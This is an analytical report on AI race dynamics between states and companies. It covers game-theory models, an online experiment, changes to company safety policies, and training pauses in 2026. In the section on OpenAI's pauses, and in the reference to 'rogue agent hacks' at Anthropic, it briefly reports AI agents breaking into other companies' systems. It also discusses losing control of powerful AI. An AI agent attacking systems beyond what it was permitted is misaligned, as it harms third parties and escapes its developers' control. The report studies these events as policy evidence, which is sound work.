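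Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. It would have to destroy the other side's weapons in a single strike or shoot down whatever survived, and it could never test such a plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys and keep its systems off computer networks. Rendall and colleagues report that other writers worry AI could find hidden submarines or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues themselves suspect that people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas would be at predicting how people might defeat them.

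Supporters of racing might value racing alone at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who doubt that the prize is so large, lower the value of racing alone to 3, so a state no longer gains by racing when its rival holds back. But this result depends on the two payoffs being exactly equal. If racing alone were worth 3.1, racing would again be the best choice whatever the rival did. Their arguments are good reasons to think the prize is smaller than its enthusiasts believe, but not that it is small enough to remove the incentive to race when a rival holds back.

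Someone who accepts all these doubts might still want to race, because being at the mercy of a rival with a decisive advantage could be so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs everything else. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

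But small chances of catastrophe count too. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing cuts the chance of a rival gaining a decisive lead from 5 to 2 percent but raises the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent. If both outcomes are equally bad, racing is a mistake, because it lowers the first risk by three percentage points and raises the second by five. If a government thinks domination by its rival would be twice as bad as a catastrophe, the three points count as six and outweigh the five, so racing looks sensible.

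A small chance of a decisive lead is therefore not enough to justify racing. Racing must also make a rival's victory less likely, and it may not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races makes its opponent more likely to race too. If Arbel and Tokson are right about leaks, racing also gives the opponent more to copy.

### Belief in the prize and its true size

Governments can race to be first even when there is nothing to gain from it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever it can actually do. Evidence that leads over rivals are short would therefore slow a race only if leaders believed it.

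Whether racing is a mistake depends on how much the winner would actually gain. A few months of extra sales would not justify even a small added risk of catastrophe. But if a lead could grow into lasting domination, a state might gain from racing even though the world as a whole would lose.

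## When restraint is stable between two rival states

A state deciding whether to race must consider its rival's choice as well as the prize. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint if the other is restrained, but races if it expects the other to race.

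In a trust dilemma, reassurance can be enough to prevent a race, because a state has no reason to race once it is confident that its rival is holding back. Reassurance does not work in a prisoner's dilemma that the states play only once, because a state would gain by racing even if it knew its rival had stopped. Restraint then requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing or a smaller prize for winning.

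### How bad a catastrophe has to look

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A pause slows a state down without taking it out of the competition, so it may still finish first. Putting simple numbers into the model shows how one dilemma turns into the other. The numbers are only an illustration:

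- A safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.
- If both states race or both pause, each wins half the time.
- A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time.
- A winner that raced causes a catastrophe with probability 15 percent, at a cost of *C* to both states. A winner that paused never does.

If both pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), while one that pauses alone expects 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.15*C*. If both race, each expects 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C*.

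| A state's expected payoff | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.63 | 0.09 | −2.61 |
| It pauses alone | −0.035 | −0.575 | −3.275 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 | −3.325 |
| Result | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing is always best |

When *C* is 1, racing gives a state a higher payoff than pausing whatever its rival does, so both race and each expects 0.275 instead of the 0.5 it would get if both paused. When *C* is 5, a state that broke a mutual pause would lower its payoff from 0.5 to 0.09, but it would still race against a racing rival, since −0.325 is better than −0.575. When *C* is 25, pausing is slightly better even against a racing rival.

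The prisoner's dilemma ends at a *C* of about 2.0, and the trust dilemma at about 21.7. These thresholds are far apart because a pause reduces the danger much more when the rival pauses too. Pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 13.5 percent to zero if the rival is also pausing, but only from 15 to 13.5 percent if the rival is racing.

Between the thresholds, pausing can be a state's better choice even if it isn't certain that its rival will pause. The state must think the chance that its rival will pause is at least 67 percent when *C* is 3, 38 percent when *C* is 5, and 14 percent when *C* is 10.

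Restraint is also easier to sustain when there is less to gain from winning or winning depends more on luck. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the prisoner's dilemma would end at a *C* of 1.1. If a lone racer won only 75 percent of the time, the two thresholds would fall to 1.2 and 4.7.

Nobody knows what value governments assign to *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that it is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023. These are weak evidence that any government has passed the first threshold. *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, so it falls if governments come to value winning more. Two of the preprint's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it will be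 safe.

### What a lone racer gains

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, presents a simpler model with the same two dilemmas. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risks. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

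Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if *c* is larger. Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.1. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 3.2, so mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost is above 3.2. If acceleration made less difference to who won, with *x* at 0.4, a cost above 0.8 would be enough.

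In this model, no shared loss *c* is large enough to make a country hold back alone, because once one country accelerates, both suffer all of *c* whether or not the other accelerates too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. If the extra danger lowered a country's payoff by more than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), that country would do better to hold back even against an accelerating rival.

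Abraham and colleagues don't estimate *A*, *B* or *c*, so their model can't show which dilemma the United States and China face. They also assume that both governments see the same payoffs. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, one government puts *C* at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried government races whatever the other does, and the more worried one, knowing this, races too. Mutual restraint requires each government to be afraid enough and to know that the other is too.

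### When one state is ahead

The model by Roussel and colleagues also covers unequal rivals, which adds a fourth outcome. Both states may pause, both may race, or they may do either, depending on trust. In the fourth, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

This last outcome occurs only if one state has a large lead. The table uses the same illustrative numbers as before, with *C* at 3, and varies the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

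| Leader's chance of winning | What the states do |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
| 80 percent | Both race |
| 95 percent | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

A leader with a 95 percent chance of winning can reasonably pause, because it still wins 68 percent of the time against a laggard that races. Its pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to about 5 percent. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 5 to 32 percent. The leader's expected payoff is then 0.53, compared with 0.95 if the laggard also paused, so the leader would have good reason to offer the laggard something in return for pausing.

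A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning is less secure. If it paused, the laggard would race, because racing would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 69 percent. The leader's chance would fall to 31 percent. An equal rival has less to gain from breaking a pause, because its chance would rise only from 50 to 90 percent.

A moderate lead can therefore make restraint harder than no lead at all. Roussel and colleagues write that mutual racing dominates when states are close to parity, but their formulas give a different result here. If this holds for the United States and China, American measures that widen a modest lead could make China less willing to pause, unless the lead became so large that the United States could safely pause alone.

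This result partly reflects how few options the states have. In the Armstrong model, a leader can add a little more safety as its lead grows, so a larger lead makes the race safer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states must either pause fully or race at a fixed level of risk. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option, which a leader with an 80 percent chance might well prefer.

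### Could racing defeat its own purpose?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that the first state to build superintelligence would dominate all others, but argue that this makes racing a mistake. They also assume that states are rational, well informed, and concerned above all with their own survival.

Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they warn that racing could start a war, because a rival might attack the leader's data centres. They see only three ways for the leader to avoid this risk. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its project, but enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety.

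A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. If the AI were powerful enough to defeat any army, it would also be powerful enough to destroy the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which is also when it would be hardest to control.

Even a safe win could be dangerous at home. The few people who controlled the AI would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. An American victory might end the democracy that supporters of the race want to protect.

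Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They use "mutual restraint" to mean that nobody builds superintelligence. Their conclusion follows easily if states care only about survival, because such a state survives under mutual restraint. It therefore gains nothing by winning and has no reason to accept even a small risk of ruin.

However, many governments want more than survival. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 1, a safe win at 1.2, and ruin or domination at 0. If racing alone would guarantee that it finishes first but carry a 15 percent chance of ruin, its expected payoff is 0.85 × 1.2, or 1.02. That is slightly better than restraint, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma again. With a 20 percent chance of ruin, the payoff falls to 0.96 and the government prefers restraint. The three dangers make a trust dilemma more likely, but they only create one if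 they are large compared with what a government hopes to gain from supremacy.

If the race is a trust dilemma, a state may need only modest confidence in its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0, although their table swaps these two figures by mistake. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 percent likely to do the same.

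### Does waiting prevent anything?

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead.

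This reasoning depends on the 20 percent staying fixed. If an agreement brought it below 10 percent, holding back would be safer. *The Manhattan Trap* treats China's choice as something the United States can influence, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, takes the rival's acceleration as given.

Its model looks at the moment when a state could deploy AGI. The AGI is safe with probability π and worth *V*, deploying it costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each state *D*. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

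first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*

Deploying first has a higher expected payoff than coming second whenever π*V* is above *I*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so the size of *D* doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose that π is 85 percent, *V* is 0.5, *I* is 0.1 and *D* is 5. Deploying first then has an expected payoff of −0.425 and coming second has one of −0.75, so a state deploys even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With the same π and *I*, it runs from about 0.12 to 1 when *D* is 5, and from about 0.12 to 4.5 when *D* is 25.

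The paper contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI race, waiting prevents nothing, because the rival will deploy anyway.

The paper differs from RAND's model and from Katzke and Futerman on that premise. It points out the difference from RAND's model, which it describes as covering the period before a race begins, when countries can still choose to cooperate.

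The two sides disagree less about payoffs than it might seem. Suppose that, in the earlier illustration, a state that pauses alone has no chance of winning instead of a 10 percent chance. Its expected payoff against a racing rival is then −0.15*C* if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it races. Racing is better by 0.425 whatever the value of *C*, as the preemption paper argues. But if the rival is pausing, pausing is still better whenever *C* is above about 2.3. So the size of a catastrophe may not affect the choice of a state that is certain its rival will race, while still giving both states a strong reason to keep a mutual pause they trust.

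The effect of an accident also depends on the premise. If a serious but survivable accident made governments more afraid of a catastrophe, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. But according to the preemption paper, such an accident would not slow the race by itself, because the prize for being first would be just as large. It could even speed up the race if each state believed its own AI was safer than its rival's. With *D* at 5, deploying first is worth an extra 0.5 to a state that thinks its own AGI is 85 percent likely to be safe and its rival's 75 percent.

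Treating the rival's acceleration as fixed seems reasonable in the last weeks of a race, when a state may have no time to negotiate. That assumption is harder to defend over several years. If Chinese developers rely on American work as much as ChinaTalk argues, their speed depends partly on American choices even without an agreement.

### Rivals that can watch each other

Over several years, states can also respond to what their rivals do. Abraham and colleagues extend RAND's model to many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. The countries keep to the baseline pace until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If they earn the same amount in the meantime whatever they do, the condition for stable restraint simplifies to

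*c* > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

This condition is easier to meet than the one for a single choice, because a state that cheats stays ahead for only one round before its rival responds. Suppose accelerating alone is worth 4 in a single choice and *c* is 1, which makes the single choice a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating is worth 0.4 and restraint is stable. If the chance is 50 percent, cheating is worth 2 and restraint fails.

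A round here is in effect the time a country takes to notice that its rival has cheated. Abraham and colleagues stress that the threat of retaliation works only if countries can detect cheating, which makes verification important even when the danger alone would not stop a race. Restraint is also easier if racing is expensive for both countries, and harder if a lone racer can profit from better AI long before it reaches AGI.

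Fudenberg and Koh model companies that respond to each other immediately, and they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They summarise risk as the effective hazard, a single rate for how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety research, and give exact limits for the levels at which companies race or hold back. In the model, profits grow at a rate α when a company develops at full speed and shrink at a rate β when its rival does, while safety research advances at a fraction *g* of full speed.

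| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Low: below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing |
| Intermediate | Racing or restraint |
| High: above (1 − *g*)α | Restraint, but not constant racing |

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At the lower limit, two companies that start level with safety research do equally well by racing and by keeping pace with that research. Below 0.5, both prefer racing to mutual restraint, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.5 and 1, they face a trust dilemma, because both prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to slow down against a rival that never will. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against such a rival, since the danger depends on the most advanced AI and stays lower until the rival catches up.

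This version is not a prisoner's dilemma because a company that breaks a pause gains nothing before its rival responds. If companies can hide their progress, restraint at intermediate hazard survives only if the delay in detection is short enough, provided that the hazard never rises above the upper limit. At high hazard, restraint can survive any delay, but at low hazard it fails even if the delay is very short.

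Faster safety research makes restraint easier. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the limits to 0.1 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' lost profits as the cost of a disaster. States have much more to lose, so if they understand the danger, they should be willing to hold back at a lower hazard than companies would.

Monitoring a rival may work less well near the end of a race. The preemption paper warns that a laggard that sees the leader about to finish might rush out an unsafe AI of its own. In RAND's repeated model, cheating also becomes more attractive as the chance that AGI arrives in the next round rises. The preemption paper proposes combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. If each state received half, neither would gain by finishing first, so the laggard would have no reason to rush.

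## What experiments and company records show

The models in the previous sections assume that competitors respond to each other's choices. The little direct evidence for this assumption comes from an online experiment and from what AI companies have published about their own decisions.

### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points in that round, whatever the rival did. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average.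 The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the points if they were tied.

Unsafe work could also cause a setback that wiped out everything the player had earned, but only if the player won or tied. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

These rules make Unsafe very tempting. The table gives a player's expected points in a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe.

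| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Choosing Unsafe once is enough to win the whole prize, and it has little downside even in the most dangerous group. Most rivals would respond, so the table shows how tempting Unsafe is rather than what would likely happen.

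Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before the experiment. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict that player's choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players in the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often (p = 1 after correction for multiple tests), and appetite for risk had no significant effect. The first result may be because a player who cut corners only occasionally faced much the same odds in both groups, as the table shows.

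The researchers added the 10 percent group later and then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 participants. Patterns found by searching are weaker evidence than confirmed predictions, because some will appear by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players responded to their rivals. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of the player choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. The coefficient for a rival's previous Unsafe choice is 0.640 (p = 0.001), or 0.607 (p = 0.002) after also controlling for the player's own first choice.

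The finding in the paper's title is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). Without the adjustment for first choices, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). The effect also depends on the player's last choice. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, falling behind went with slightly fewer Unsafe choices (the coefficients add up to about +0.17).

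The game's rules could explain the title's finding without any fear of losing. Setbacks happened only to players who won or tied, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra points without risk. A real developer in third place doesn't have that protection, because its models can cause accidents too.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players imitate successful strategies. In its standard version, the best strategy is to copy the rival after starting Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent, or Safe when it is 90 percent. Real players behaved no differently at these two risk levels, and the model fits their behavior better if its simulated players act more randomly.

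The experiment has two larger limits as evidence about AI. First, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the rival and everyone else. Second, every participant had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition, so they cannot tell how often the same people would have chosen Unsafe when working alone or for a smaller prize. They also warn that their coefficients describe associations, not causes, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

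### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies have written this kind of conditional behaviour into their safety policies. Anthropic used to promise that it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company now separates its own plans from the measures it recommends to the whole industry, and writes of those measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

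Anthropic cites its rivals as the reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this had not happened yet.

An appendix lists the situations in which Anthropic still makes promises about its most capable future models, roughly the models that could produce two years of AI progress in one year.

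| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every rival | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Every rival at the frontier has strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, with a delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
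| A close rival has weak safeguards | None |

The last row is missing from the appendix, although that row describes the most dangerous kind of race in the models. The promise in the first row resembles how the leader behaves in the Armstrong model, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to competition, but also to tests that could not settle whether a model had become dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and the need for safeguards that no company could put in place alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible". Anthropic would have struggled to keep a promise to meet that standard even without competitors. The post also does not prove that competition drove the change, because a company that simply wanted fewer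 constraints could have blamed its rivals too.

Anthropic gave up part of its commitment to stop, but the policy now requires it to disclose more. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some cases, have outside experts review it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, the power to request such reviews.

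OpenAI had given itself similar room a year earlier. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The clause doesn't itself loosen any requirement. Before making an adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

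*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains why such conditions may not be enough. A company can rarely be sure how capable a competitor's model is or how weak its safeguards are, so it may wrongly conclude that it can weaken its own safeguards without adding risk. Some risks also grow with the number of users. If two companies sell models that give bad medical advice, more people get bad advice than if only one did.

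Suppose, using invented figures, that two companies each underestimate the other's safeguards by 10 percent and set their own 5 percent above that estimate. Each adjustment then lowers safeguards by about 5.5 percent. After ten adjustments, safeguards have fallen to 57 percent of their original level, although each company has always believed it was the more careful one.

OpenAI's clause might matter less than it seems, because the company's Preparedness Framework may have contained few binding requirements to loosen. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that the framework as a whole does not oblige the company to carry out any particular safety practice.

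Competition can also spread safety policies. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This is only his own account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei partly agrees, accepting that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

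### Has testing become shorter?

In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Even if the reports are right, they are weak evidence that competition makes developers careless. OpenAI says it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and uses automated tests to keep up. A short review of a small update could be as thorough as a long review of a new model. A comparison of similar models would be more convincing if it showed that OpenAI did less testing on those it released soon after a rival's launch.

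The changelog in Anthropic's policy is a better source because it gives dates and exact changes. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first used a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, it narrowed the range of dishonest insiders that those safeguards had to stop. It argued that such insiders did little to increase the risks in question.

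Both changes made the policy easier to follow, and neither changelog entry mentions a rival. Competition may still have contributed, since a company under pressure to release models has more reason to notice that a rule is inconvenient. The changelog is not enough to tell whether it did.

### OpenAI's pauses

In early August 2026, OpenAI paused any work on its upcoming Astra model that did not meet new security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 18 August it announced a further slowdown. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations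 continued, as did Astra work that already met the new requirements.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for pacing development. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

The pause supports the premise that caution slows development. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitored. The company had previously reserved the right to loosen its rules because of a rival. After an accident of its own, however, it began rewriting its Preparedness Framework with tougher safeguards than before, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier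 RL Training*.

The slowdown affected some research more than others. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved projects to more secure environments, according to Help Net Security. The company also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before releasing the model, which could delay the release further.

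*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that one rival, Anthropic, paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. But Anthropic acted after incidents involving its own models, so its pause does not show that restraint by one company encourages restraint by another. Meta, by contrast, pressed ahead, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

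By late September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic had also paused for several weeks, so OpenAI's two-week pause in August doesn't explain the lead.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

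Anthropic's smaller research projects continued during the pause and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. It had released its latest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, three weeks before the announcement.

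A six-week delay is long among American developers, since a typical leading model has stayed on top of Epoch AI's index for seven weeks. It is modest compared with the American lead over China. If Chinese models are six and a half months behind, the delay would use up about a fifth of that lead, or less if Chinese developers depend on American work as much as ChinaTalk argues.

There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response to Amodei's announcement. OpenAI replied within hours with a proposal for shared limits rather than a matching delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. Google finished those models before the announcement, so they are not a reaction to it.

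It is also too early to tell whether the delay will let a rival overtake Anthropic. The postponed model would not have been ready by December even without the delay, so any effect would show up in 2027, when Anthropic releases that model and its rivals release theirs.

### What a company's own account can prove

Outsiders can read a company's safety policy but can't easily verify a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough to continue.

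However, the same post reports that Anthropic had already told prospective investors in October that it was postponing a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so this is stronger evidence than an essay that the delay is real. It also suggests that Anthropic decided to postpone the run before the public could give it credit.

It is less clear whether the delay hurt Anthropic. The company went public on 19 November, and its shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently did not see it as a disaster. A longer delay earlier in the year may have hurt the company more. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably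 given up a significant part of its lead of several months.

Several causes could explain each pause. Axios reported, in an article republished by Ya Libnan, that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company that ignored these employees might lose them to a rival, so competition for staff could slow the race that competition for customers speeds up.

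The companies may also have paused out of self-interest. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which exposed OpenAI to legal and political trouble. Better protection against theft keeps Anthropic's models from competitors as well as criminals. A company can pause because of the harm it would bear itself, even if it ignores the harm to others (the hazard externality). The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will give up some speed when they feel threatened, but weaker evidence that they will do so to protect others.

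Still, these cases don't fit the simplest version of the race argument, in which a developer never slows down unless its rivals do. Anthropic's February policy promised a delay only if the company was clearly ahead or all its close rivals were careful. Anthropic delayed even though neither condition seems to have applied, since Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

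He has also said the delay will continue past January if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress. Extending it after a rival had taken a clear lead would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would then know what it was giving up.

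## How racing weakens rules

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to pause and can resume at any time. Only governments can impose a limit that also binds the companies' rivals, but governments compete with each other too. Officials may reject a rule because a rival state would gain from it, loosen one to attract companies, or suspect that a rival's proposal is a trap. AI may also change faster than governments can write and enforce laws. All of this has happened in recent years, but officials usually had other reasons for their decisions too, so it is hard to tell how much the race mattered.

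### Refusing to let China catch up

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) treats regulation as a handicap in a race for "global dominance". It directs federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to limit AI funding for states whose laws might make the money less effective. It also calls on American diplomats to argue for AI governance that promotes innovation. The White House complains that the United Nations, the G7 and similar bodies have too often proposed burdensome rules or been influenced by Chinese companies.

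The same plan includes a strict rule on biology that would not slow the next AI model. The rule would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The White House wants to enforce this instead of relying on voluntary promises.

Trump brought up the race again in September 2026, after Amodei and several other executives called for a slower pace. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he worried about losing the American lead over China and thought winning would help deal with AI's risks. He accepted that the country could have "guardrails" but did not name any. Two weeks later, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he ruled out "putting on brakes". He also rejected joint work with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects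 combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). On 29 September, he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He did sign a voluntary accord with several of those companies the same day.

That statement directly presents a rival's gain as a reason to reject limits, but Trump also had another reason. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the companies' fears "a hoax". If he believes that, he would have no reason to slow AI down even if China had no AI industry. His argument also differs from the Armstrong model, in which a large lead makes it easier to be cautious. Trump treats a large lead as a reason not to slow down, and a small lead would presumably be an even stronger reason.

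The White House has restrained a leading American developer when it feared harm at home. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks because it thought users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The Straits Times notes that the government had to use export control law because the United States has no law on AI safety.

Congress has also rejected the race argument at least once. In 2025 some Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson describe how a trade group, a lobbyist and a series of advertisements presented the ban as a way to beat China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Many of those senators believed that the United States was in an AI race with China. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere.

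### Loosening rules to attract companies

Governments that want companies to invest at home can end up competing to have the weakest rules, as bank regulators sometimes have. Suppose, using invented figures, that two countries each have a safety rule, and that repealing either rule would cause $1.5 billion of harm a year in each country. A country that repeals its rule alone also attracts a company worth $2 billion a year from the other. It gains $0.5 billion overall, while the other country loses $3.5 billion. If the second country also repeals its rule, the company has no reason to move and each country loses $3 billion. The second country is still better off than if it had kept its rule, so both repeal, although both would have done better to keep their rules.

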